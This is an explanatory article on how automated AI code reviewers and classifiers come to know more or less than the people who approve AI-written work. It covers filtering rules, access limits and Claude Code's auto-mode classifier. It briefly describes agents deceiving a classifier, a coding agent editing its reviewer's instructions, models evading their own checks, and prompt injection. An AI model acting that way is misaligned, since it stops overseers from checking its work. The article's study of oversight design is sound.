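# Information asymmetry between automated reviewers and human overseers of AI systems

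## Who reviews, who decides, and what each of them knows

Information asymmetry between automated reviewers and human overseers arises when an AI system checks a piece of work and ends up with more information about it than the person authorised to approve it. Economists use the term when one party in a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not, as when the seller of a used car knows about a worn gearbox. Automated review is unusual because the party with more information is a system that the overseer's own organisation brought in to inform the overseer.

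The problem is now a practical one in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's AI code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change proposed inside it.

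Three parties take part in such a review. The author is the person or AI system that produced the work. The automated reviewer is an AI system that examines the work and reports on it or makes a decision about it. The overseer is the person with the right to approve, reject or stop the work. The work, called the artifact, may be a code change, a log of an AI agent's actions or a document. Most of the evidence comes from code review, since public software projects record who commented on a change and who approved it.

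### From proposal to merge

A software team keeps its project's files and their history in a repository. Authors usually work on a branch, a separate line of development, rather than editing the main version directly. They then open a pull request on a code-hosting platform such as GitHub, whose *About pull requests* defines it as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Reviewers discuss the proposal, the author revises it, and somebody merges it. The pull request page gathers the author's description, the comments, the results of automated tests and the diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes.

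A reviewer ends a review with one of three decisions, which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists as comment, approve and request changes. An approval is only advisory unless administrators protect the branch so that nobody can merge into it until a set number of people with write permission have approved. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several additions to this rule, such as requiring approval from the designated owner of the affected code, or automatically dismissing approvals when the author adds new code. Administrators can bypass these rules by default. As of mid-2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, the person who assigned a task to GitHub's own coding agent could not supply the required approval for the agent's changes.

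Automated reviewers comment on the same page as people. Their reviews do not count toward the required approvals by default, but administrators can now change that for GitHub's reviewer, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). When a person approves, GitHub stores the exact state of the diff at that moment, but approval rules do not require evidence of how much of it the person read.

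### A change to forty files

Suppose a team maintains the booking software for a chain of clinics. The software stores appointments in each clinic's local time, and a developer assigns a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own, to convert everything to universal time. The agent changes 40 files and opens a pull request. An automated reviewer reads the whole repository, runs the tests and makes twelve findings, meaning possible defects it has identified, whether or not it reports them. It posts two comments, one about reminder emails that would show the wrong hour and one about a calendar export that crashes when an appointment has no end time. The agent fixes both problems. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the repository, reads the two comments, sees that the tests pass and approves the pull request.

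Three defects enter the main branch with her approval. Running the conversion script twice shifts every appointment a second time. A monthly report now puts late-evening appointments on the wrong day. A laboratory's system outside the repository reads the appointment table directly and still treats its times as local. The reviewer's twelve findings included the first two defects, but it posted neither. It did not find the third because it could not see the laboratory's system.

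This set-up is ordinary. Until August 2026, GitHub's automated reviewer did not review pull requests of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines, and it gave only a limited review to work by GitHub's own agent when a repository requested reviews automatically. GitHub (2026) announced the end of both restrictions.

Two measures describe how well such a reviewer performs. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. The clinic change contained five real defects. The reviewer had twelve findings, of which four were real defects and eight were false alarms. It posted two comments, both correct, so its precision was 100% (2 of 2) and its recall was 40% (2 of 5). If it had posted all twelve findings, recall would have doubled to 80% (4 of 5), but precision would have fallen to about 33% (4 of 12). The maintainer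 can judge precision by checking the comments she gets, but she cannot judge recall that way because she doesn't know how many defects went unreported.

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its economic model, real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information. Similarly, a human maintainer has the right to reject a code change, but the automated reviewer's choice of comments largely determines whether she will.

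### Four gaps

The maintainer did not learn of the two withheld defects because of a reporting gap, in which the reviewer, or a filter after it, does not pass on everything the reviewer found. She could open all 40 files, and she had time for ten more comments and would have understood them. Such gaps are partly a design choice, since Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. Their reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's cloud coding agent writes entirely by itself. On the other 64%, the overseer gets a clean review, one that reports no findings, and cannot tell from it whether the reviewer found nothing or withheld findings.

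In a variation of this story, the gap is instead one of access. An administrator has connected the reviewer to the clinics' incident tracker, for which the maintainer has no login. The reviewer posts everything it finds, including a finding that rests on an incident from last year. The maintainer can follow the reasoning but cannot look up the incident, so she has to take it on trust. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot reviewer describes similar connections to issue trackers and incident tools. It also lists files that the reviewer skips, including log files and the files that declare which outside packages a project uses. The overseer has more access to those files than the reviewer does.

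An attention gap occurs when the overseer could have read the material but did not. Here the maintainer has the same access as the reviewer, and all twelve findings are on the page with the test output beside them. But she has nine other pull requests waiting, so she reads only the top two comments and approves the change.

Public records give some idea of how often people visibly take part in reviewing agents' work, but they are a poor measure of how often people read it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had comments from AI systems only, 10% from people only and 31% from both. A maintainer can study a change closely and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues warn against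 taking their figures as proof of weaker oversight. Human-written pull requests showed a similar pattern. In repositories that had both kinds, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

People also seem to ration their attention by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects that merge some changes without review, the unreviewed share of agents' pull requests is 69% for changes to tests and 25% for bug fixes, while the share for human authors hardly varies by type. It also finds that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones in every month it covers. Either hasty reading or simpler changes could explain the faster merging.

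The last of the four is the understanding gap, where the overseer reads the material but cannot judge it. The maintainer reads all twelve findings but cannot tell whether the one about the conversion script is right, because she does not know how the database treats the hour that repeats when the clocks go back. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade review comments found it very hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found that it was correct only after an hour's digging.

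That hour makes the last two gaps hard to tell apart. A reader who can't follow a comment in five minutes may understand it after an afternoon, so some of what looks like a lack of understanding is a lack of time. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. If they are right, attention gaps will be the usual problem for some time, and understanding gaps will often follow from them. Separating the four still matters because the fixes differ and can work against each other. A login for the incident tracker closes an access gap but doesn't help a maintainer who has no time to use it, and a reviewer that posts all twelve findings closes the reporting gap but takes more of her attention.

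### Knowing less than the author, knowing less than the reviewer

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, where the problem was to make effective use of limited human oversight in training AI systems. By 2022 the emphasis had moved from people's limited time to their limited ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both concerns, citing the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

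Bowman and colleagues tested the effects of lacking knowledge and lacking time separately. In one task, participants answered exam questions from specialised subjects they had not studied. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. Each task had only four participants after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group, so the results show that such help can work but give little idea of how reliably.

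Much of this research starts from an overseer who knows less than the author. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common picture as a weaker, trusted judge evaluating the output of a powerful but untrusted model, with help from that same model or other powerful models. An automated reviewer is one way to provide such help, but the overseer may then also know less than the reviewer. In the clinic example, the agent's working log might show that it first tried another conversion method and dropped it after errors it could not explain. If neither the reviewer nor the maintainer receives that log, the maintainer knows less than the author, and more comments from the reviewer would not help her. In the case of the faulty conversion script, however, the reviewer had already identified the defect and could have told her with one more comment.

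The two shortfalls can overlap when the same model writes and reviews the code. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for both, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that it is learning to evade its own checks. They report that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on the model's code and on human code, but say they have no clean, direct way to measure this.

The overseer can also be the better-informed party. Trębacz pointed out in her talk that the automated reviewer has to guess at the developers' intentions, and often at the full environment in which the code will run. Some false alarms come from these guesses. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* leaves people to decide the trade-offs that depend on an organisation's goals, including whether to build a feature at all. Much of what people know about these matters is never written down. *Why Are Agentic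 Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests from agents, notes that a rejection may reflect workflow constraints or an undocumented decision rather than a fault in the agent's work.

The maintainer of the booking software, for instance, may know that the clinics will retire the monthly report in three weeks, so the defect in it is hardly worth fixing. She may also know that the laboratory reads the appointment table. The reviewer has read every line that changes the table but has no way to learn about the laboratory. The maintainer has not read those lines, and neither of the reviewer's two comments mentions the table.

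## Which parts of the work each party can see

The maintainer of the clinics' booking software and the automated reviewer start from the same pull request but read different material. She reads a web page that GitHub lays out for people, while the reviewer reads the files themselves and may have connections to systems outside the repository. Some of this difference is only a matter of convenience, since she could open most of those files. In the strict sense, an access gap exists only when one of them cannot open something the other has read.

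### What the pull request page shows

The page mainly shows the diff, so the maintainer sees the changed lines and a little of the code around them. GitHub also lets teams mark files as generated, usually because a program wrote them, and hides those files in the diff by default. Teams mark these files by writing patterns in a settings file in the repository, and a pattern that is too broad will also hide handwritten code.

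GitHub doesn't load very large changes in full on the page. It caps the diff for one pull request at 20,000 lines or one megabyte of raw data, and the diff for a single file at 20,000 lines or 500 kilobytes. GitHub (2025) has tested a view for pull requests with many changes that shows one file at a time, which makes the page run faster. A person reading 40 files that way may find it harder to notice that two of them treat the same appointment differently. In August 2026, GitHub lifted a similar size limit on its automated reviewer, which can now review a pull request that a person cannot load in full on the page.

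The maintainer can get around all of these limits by expanding a hidden file, or by copying the whole branch to her own computer and reading it there. If she misses a defect because she never opened the hidden file containing it, that is an attention gap, although hiding the file contributed to it.

The same file can also look different to a person and a model. GitHub shows people formatted previews of some files, such as documents with headings and links, while a model usually works from the raw text. Text can also be invisible to a person but legible to a model. GitHub warns when a file contains hidden characters, as it did on a pull request by the developer Jean Mertz, and recommends opening the file in an editor that reveals them. GitHub's automated reviewer skips SVG images, which a person can view.

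### What the reviewer can open

GitHub's reviewer, Copilot code review, used to look little beyond the diff. In October 2025 GitHub released a preview in which it could gather context from the whole project, including other code, the directory structure and references between pieces of code. The feature became available to all paying users in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*. "Agentic" here means that the model chooses which files to open and which tools to use during the review. In the clinic's case, the model might start from a changed function, search for the files that call it and find the monthly report, which is not in the diff because the coding agent never changed it.

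This wider access seems to make reviews more useful. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* credits the new design with an initial 8.1% increase in positive feedback, and OpenAI also found that access to the repository improved its reviewer. GitHub's figure measures developers' reactions to the comments they received, so it cannot show whether the reviewer misses fewer defects.

The reviewer also reads linked pull requests and linked issues, the bug reports and requests that a change is meant to address. It can carry what it learns from one review to the next. GitHub (2026) built a memory that its reviewer shares with its coding agent and command-line tool. A comment may therefore rest on something from an earlier pull request that the maintainer never saw. If the coding agent used the same memory to write the change, a mistaken note in it could cause errors in both the change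 and its review.

All of this material belongs to the project, and a maintainer with enough time could find most of it. But the reviewer can also connect to outside systems that the maintainer may not have access to. In July 2026 GitHub made these connections generally available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to other tools and data. GitHub's *Copilot code review* lists issue trackers, documentation systems and service catalogues among the possible sources. An administrator enters the connection in the repository's settings, along with an access token, a kind of password for software. The reviewer uses that token regardless of which accounts the maintainer has, as with the clinics' incident tracker.

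GitHub reduces the risk by giving the reviewer read-only access to these systems and by labeling each comment to show whether the reviewer used outside context to write it. The maintainer can tell from the label that a comment may rest on something she cannot open, but the labels don't help when a review has no comments. Connections that a team has set up for GitHub's coding agent also apply to the reviewer automatically, so the AI author and the AI reviewer may share a source that the human overseer lacks.

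The reviewer's access also varies between reviews. It gathers context using GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. If that service fails or is unavailable, GitHub still produces a review, but without the wider context. The clinic's reviewer would then be unlikely to find a problem in a file outside the diff.

Teams also give the reviewer written instructions, but it may receive less of them than the team assumes. Until June 2026, Copilot read only the first 4,000 characters of an instruction file, according to GitHub (2026), so its reviews could miss a rule near the bottom of a long file. In the same month, GitHub (2026) added support for AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that a team can share across several AI tools.

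Copilot takes these instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can try out changes to them before merging. The clinic's coding agent could therefore edit the instructions Copilot uses to review the agent's work. The edit would appear in the diff, but the maintainer would have to notice it and understand what it does.

Administrators can keep files away from the reviewer too. Since June 2026 it has skipped files that an organisation excludes from Copilot, whether because they are sensitive or irrelevant. Cloudflare similarly removes lock files, which record exact package versions, before its own reviewer starts. The maintainer may therefore be able to read a changed file that the reviewer never opened, and a clean review does not cover that file.

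### Access gaps that protect private material

Organisations sometimes want a model to read material that people should not. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. Anthropic wanted to protect users' privacy and spare staff from reading distressing conversations, and the millions of messages a day were far too many for people to read.

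In Clio, a model first notes the topic and other attributes of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the remaining summaries and removes those that contain private information. Analysts browse the summaries that are left without reading the conversations behind them.

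Analysts normally cannot check a summary against its sources, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew. They generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages, and Clio sorted them into the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio describes common topics correctly. However, its minimum group size removes any topic confined to a few accounts, so one person's dangerous project would normally be missing from the results even if the model had described it perfectly. Anthropic runs separate safety classifiers on conversations, and it has used Clio to find cases that those classifiers miss or flag wrongly.

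The protection may also be incomplete. Tamkin and colleagues found no groups with private data in an audit of 5,000 conversations, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies ways to extract private information from such summaries.

Commercial secrecy creates a similar problem for people who buy information. A buyer wants to read a document before paying for it, but once she has read it, she no longer needs to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, in which an AI agent inspects documents for the buyer. The agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with whole passages and their prices. The buyer's agent picks the three most relevant from up to 50 passages, reads them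 and decides which to buy. The system then erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory, and the agent answers the question using only the passages it bought.

The agents in the simulation were buying passages from 725 research papers about language models. They produced better answers when they could inspect passages before buying than when they had to choose by details such as paper and section titles. The simulation makes agents forget the passages they don't buy, but a real seller would need some other reason to believe that an agent had forgotten them. The buyer also has to trust her agent, because she never sees the rejected passages and cannot tell whether any were valuable.

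Some of the original asymmetry also remains when a model inspects the information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of an event that a buyer thinks is 10% likely. One piece of information raises her estimate to 40%. A second puts the first in context and lowers the estimate to 20%. A seller who knows both, and whose payment depends on how much the information appears to improve the buyer's forecast, earns more by offering only the first. A model could then read everything on offer and still lack the fact that would change its meaning. The paper proposes letting the model buy further information about each offer before it decides, and keep that information when it makes the final choice.

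The clinic's reviewer had this problem when it read the code for the appointment table without knowing about the laboratory. Suppose the laboratory lets a model inspect its confidential software and report only whether the change is safe. The reviewer could find the third defect, but the maintainer would have to accept its verdict without being able to examine the evidence.

AI developers have also limited who can read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of this reasoning, while the company could read the original. Someone who judges a model's work from such a summary cannot tell what the summary leaves out, and neither could a reviewing model from another company.

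### A reviewer that gets less than the user

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated reviewer works from much less than the user can see. This reviewer is a second model, called the classifier, that decides whether the agent may take an action that might otherwise need the user's permission, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are requests to run a command, fetch a web page or use some other tool. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages, including its reasoning, and the tools' results.

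Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without a check, partly because the user can review the edits later in the project's history. Most of the actions that do reach the classifier are commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent might claim that the user had already approved a deletion, or that the files were its own. Copilot's reviewer, by contrast, reads the pull request's description, which the author may have written to make the change look good.

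Tool results pose a different danger, called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to take control of the agent. If the classifier read the same page, the attacker might take control of it too. The classifier can often judge an action without reading the page. When an agent tries to send passwords to an unknown address, for example, the classifier can tell from the user's messages alone that nobody asked for that. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

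Anthropic also compared this design with alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on a set of cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence on the decision. Given only the tool calls, the classifier let through the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested. The published set of real cases had only 52 actions, so it supports the choice for this product more than any general rule about how much a reviewer should see.

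The main drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to run the clinics' conversion script on the test database. The agent lists the databases, picks one called clinic-7 and runs the script on it. The classifier receives the developer's instruction and the command but not the list, which shows that clinic-7 is the live database. Anthropic gives the similar case of a job number that the user never mentioned. The classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it, and Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

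The same restriction causes other problems. Anthropic tells users that if the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the classifier does not receive the result. It treats the repository as private unless the name and host, or something else it can read, suggest otherwise. If a command deletes a folder whose name is stored elsewhere, the classifier may be unable to identify the folder, in which case it blocks the command by default.

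The classifier can also lose context in long sessions and when agents divide the work. It looks for the user's earlier instructions in the conversation at each check, so it can miss a rule such as "don't push" if Claude Code has shortened the conversation to save space. When one agent hands a task to another, the first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, which can make everything the second agent does look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handover.

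More access would not fix every mistake. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader permission than it was. It already had the user's words, so the gap was closer to one in understanding than in access.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this was its main response to a set of attacks, supplied by the AI safety company Apollo Research, that had got past the classifier. Anthropic now also includes the project's standing instructions to the agent, and leaves out tool calls that only look something up. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the repository and passes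 the result to the classifier, which therefore receives this information without everything else the agent has read. Anthropic describes these inputs only for checks that Claude Code itself sends, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the review instead.

Anthropic also limits who can change the classifier's rules. The classifier ignores auto mode settings stored in the project, since a downloaded repository could otherwise grant itself permissions. But it reads the project's standing instructions, so a repository can still influence it somewhat.

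The user sees more of the agent's work than the classifier does but learns little about the classifier's decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the user in most sessions sees the name of the rule it applied, such as "Data Exfiltration", but no written explanation.

The table lists who can see each kind of material in these systems.

| System | Material | AI system that examines the material | Person who relies on it |
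|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | Changed lines | Reads them, except in skipped or excluded files | Sees them on the page, except in hidden files and beyond the size limits |
| Copilot code review | Rest of the repository | Opens files as needed, except excluded ones | Can open the files outside the diff |
| Copilot code review | Connected trackers and documents | Reads them where an administrator has set up access | Needs a separate login |
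| Clio | Conversations | Reads them | Does not see them in Clio |
| Clio | Summaries of groups | Writes and audits them | Sees those that pass the size and privacy checks |
| Information Bazaar | Passages bought | Reads and keeps them | Can see them |
| Information Bazaar | Passages rejected | Reads them, then loses them | Never sees them |
| OpenAI's o1 at release | Original reasoning | Reads it to write a summary | Sees only the summary |
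| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages | Reads them | Wrote them |
| Claude Code auto mode | Tool calls | Reads them, except simple lookups | Can read them in the session |
| Claude Code auto mode | Agent's own messages | Does not receive them | Can read them in the session |
| Claude Code auto mode | Tool results | Does not receive them, though a separate program scans them | Can read them in the session |

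## How findings are filtered before they reach the overseer

The clinics' maintainer never learned of two defects that the automated reviewer had found, because material is filtered out at several stages before any comment is published. Software may remove some files before the model starts. The reviewer's developers instruct it to ignore certain kinds of problem. As it reads the code, it identifies possible problems, tests some of them and drops those it rates as unlikely or trivial. In many products, a second model or a vote among several runs of the same model then removes more. The remaining comments appear on the pull request page, sometimes with a verdict on the whole change.

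Companies build most of these filters on purpose, because developers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. In *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes an early attempt in which it gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. The model made many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist and recommended adding error handling to functions that already had it. For *CR-Bench* (2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues gathered feedback from engineers who use commercial review tools and concluded that noise makes developers less productive and less willing to adopt the tools.

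The clinic example shows how a fuller review can do less good. The coding agent fixed both problems that the reviewer reported. Only four of the reviewer's twelve findings were real. If it had posted all twelve and the maintainer had followed up fewer than half, chosen more or less at random, she would have dealt with fewer than two real defects on average. She would have dealt with none if she had switched the reviewer off.

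### OpenAI's reporting rule

Trębacz and colleagues express this reasoning as a formula. They want OpenAI's code reviewer to report findings that make the following quantity as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. A finding is worth reporting if the result is above zero. The result can be below zero even for a correct finding, such as a typo in a private research notebook.

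Suppose that catching a defect saves $100, checking a finding costs $10, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage. If a finding has probability P of being real, reporting it is worth an average of 100P − 10 − 20(1 − P) = 120P − 30 dollars. This is positive when P is above 0.25, so the reviewer reports anything it considers more than 25% likely to be real.

The threshold falls as the possible damage rises. If the defect would cost 1,000, the reviewer should report it at a probability of about 3%. A higher cost of checking raises the threshold. If checking costs 40 instead of 10, the threshold doubles from 25% to 50%. Under this rule, the reviewer therefore tends to withhold the findings that an overseer would take longest to judge, unless it is fairly confident or the possible damage is large.

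OpenAI can also instruct the same model to report only the most critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as it can. The default favours precision, and teams can adjust it in their own instructions. During training, OpenAI instead uses automated checks that try to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it tolerates more false alarms, which no developer has to read.

Giving a reviewer better access can improve both precision and recall. GPT-5 found many serious problems in recent changes to popular open-source projects when it saw only the diff, but it also raised many false alarms. OpenAI found that the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. A reviewer that can run code can test whether a script is safe to run twice instead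 of guessing.

Authors changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud agent, and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Inside OpenAI, the overall rate was 52.7%. These rates only roughly indicate the reviewer's precision, because authors may ignore correct comments or make needless changes in response to wrong ones. They don't indicate its recall, because nobody can act on a finding that the reviewer withheld.

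When access stays the same, looking harder for bugs can find more of them but also increase the share of useless comments. Pereira and colleagues tested this on 174 pull requests from established open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that somebody later fixed. They compared having a model review the diff once with having it go back over the code to look for missed bugs and refine its comments. The second look raised GPT-5.2's recall from 27.0% to 32.8%, or from 47 known bugs to 57. However, the number of useful comments for each useless one fell from 5.11 to 1.95. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, it fell from 2.89 to 0.91, so more than half of that model's comments were useless.

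The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 found ten more known bugs but made about 160 more useless comments. At the illustrative costs above, those comments would cost about 4,800 and the bugs would save 1,000. A team guarding against very expensive failures might still accept that trade-off. The exact ratio of useless comments to bugs has probably changed since, because both models are old and neither set-up let them open the rest of the repository. Another model sorted the comments into useful and useless, so its mistakes affect the result.

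### Ten findings at 20% each

The reviewer of the booking software withheld ten of its twelve findings. Suppose it gave each of the ten a 20% chance of being real. Using the figures above, each scores 120 × 0.2 − 30 = −6, so the reviewer withholds them all. If the findings are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The maintainer approves a change that very likely still has a defect, without seeing any sign of this on the page.

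If the findings depend on each other, the chance of at least one defect can be much lower. All ten might rest on the same assumption about how the database stores times, in which case they are either all real or all false, and the chance is only 20%. The expected number of defects is two whether the findings are independent or perfectly correlated, but in the correlated case it comes from a 20% chance of ten defects at once. To estimate the risk of the whole change, the reviewer would need to know how the findings are connected as well as how likely each one is.

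The rule's arithmetic is correct. If the maintainer had to check ten independent findings one by one, she would spend 100 on checking and lose another 160 to the eight expected false alarms, but save only 200. That would leave her 60 worse off, so the reviewer is right to spare her the checking.

But she is deciding about the whole change, and she can do more than check comments. She could ask the agent to split the change into smaller parts, wait for a weekend when the clinics are closed, or do a trial run of the conversion on a copy of the database. If the trial run costs 50 and would expose any of the ten defects, it saves 200 on average, a net gain of 150. She has little reason to order it, however, when the reviewer's only two comments are about problems the agent has already fixed.

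The rule also undervalues correlated findings. If all ten depend on one assumption, the maintainer can settle them with a single check that costs 10. That check has a 20% chance of preventing ten defects worth 1,000 in total, so a comment about the assumption would be worth 174 after allowing for a false alarm. A reviewer that scores the findings separately counts a saving of only 100 for each and posts none of them.

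The formula also includes no penalty for what people infer when the reviewer reports nothing. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Even a count of withheld findings would give the maintainer a reason to consider a trial run.

The reviewer can reduce the problem by testing its suspicions before it applies the rule. A 20% suspicion about the conversion script becomes close to 0% or 100% once the reviewer has run the script twice on test data. OpenAI varied how much computation its reviewer could use and found that more computation mostly improved calibration (how well the reviewer's confidence matches its accuracy) and reduced false alarms. The experiment used only problems that people had already identified, so it cannot show whether a longer review would have uncovered others.

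### Cloudflare's pipeline

Cloudflare has published a detailed account of its filters. Its review system starts when an engineer opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request). Software removes lock files, copies of outside packages, compressed code and most files labelled as program-generated. Cloudflare makes an exception for database migrations, the scripts that change how a database is organised, because the tools that write them often add the same label.

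The system next decides how many reviewers the change needs. A change of up to ten lines in no more than 20 files gets one general reviewer and a coordinator, the model that assembles the final review. Bigger changes get more reviewers, up to seven specialists in areas such as security, performance and documentation. Any change to a file whose path suggests it relates to security gets the full set. The clinics' conversion would also get the full set, because it touches 40 files.

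Cloudflare tells each specialist what to report and what to leave out. The security reviewer must not report theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions, suggest extra safeguards where the main ones are adequate, or flag problems in unchanged code that the merge request does not affect. Cloudflare considers such exclusions the most valuable part of its instructions, because without them developers would get so many speculative warnings that they would learn to ignore them. But the exclusions also depend on the model's sense of what is unlikely. A reviewer with similar instructions might dismiss the danger of running the clinics' script twice, which a maintainer who has restarted a failed conversion would take seriously.

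The specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion, and pass it to the coordinator. The coordinator merges duplicates, reconsiders how serious each problem is and applies what Cloudflare calls a "reasonableness filter", which drops speculation, minor quibbles, false alarms and findings that conflict with the project's conventions. If the coordinator isn't sure about a finding, it can read the source code. However, it works from the specialists' reports and doesn't see which tools they used to reach their conclusions, so it can lack information they had, as the overseer does, though to a lesser degree.

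The coordinator then decides on the whole merge request. It approves if the specialists found nothing or made only suggestions, and approves with comments if there are some warnings but no risk to production. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any approval it has already given. It blocks the merge if there is a critical finding or a risk to production. Cloudflare says these rules favour approval. The outcome also depends heavily on how the coordinator rates severity, since relabeling one critical finding as a warning can turn a block into an approval.

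Engineers can override the system by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the reviewers found. They did so 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proud of this figure, which suggests that engineers rarely found the system intolerable. It is weaker evidence that the blocks were correct, because a system that leans toward approval has few blocks to override.

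A developer can also close a finding after the system has posted it by replying "won't fix" or "acknowledged", which the reviewer treats as resolving the matter. If the developer disagrees and gives a reason, the coordinator reads it and either resolves the comment or argues back. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot now resolves its own comments when it finds that a new commit has dealt with the problem. This keeps the page tidy, but a maintainer who reads only the open comments is relying on Copilot's judgement that the fix worked.

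Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. It produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, a rate Cloudflare deliberately kept low. The total probably counts some defects more than once, because the system repeats an unfixed finding each time it reviews a new version of the change. The published figures omit how many findings the coordinator dropped, so outsiders cannot tell whether the specialists flagged few possible defects or the coordinator discarded most of them.

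### Votes and second opinions

When GitHub began building Copilot code review in 2024, it aimed for thoroughness, but it came to believe that developers wanted fewer, more useful comments. In March 2026 GitHub wrote, "Silence is better than noise," and reported that Copilot made no comment in 29% of its reviews.

GitHub tracked developers' reactions to Copilot's comments and whether they fixed the problems it flagged. A company that tunes its reviewer only on such feedback will learn much more about the reviewer's false alarms than about the problems it didn't report.

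Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces GitHub's November 2026 announcement of a new design that gives the same change to several reviewers. GitHub explains that if one run of a model has a 60% chance of noticing a bug, the chance that at least one run notices it rises to 84% with two independent runs and 94% with three. More runs also produce more false alarms, so GitHub needs a way to combine the results.

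GitHub's cheapest level of review, called Lite, filters findings by vote. Four runs of one model review the change, software groups the findings that describe the same problem, and Copilot posts those that enough runs report. GitHub gives an example with three reviewers and three findings. All three reviewers report that a program uses the wrong unit of time, two report that renaming a product leaves the old name in temporary storage, and one warns of a crash that cannot happen. With a threshold of one vote, Copilot posts all three findings, including the false alarm. With two votes it posts only the two real bugs, and with three it misses the product name bug.

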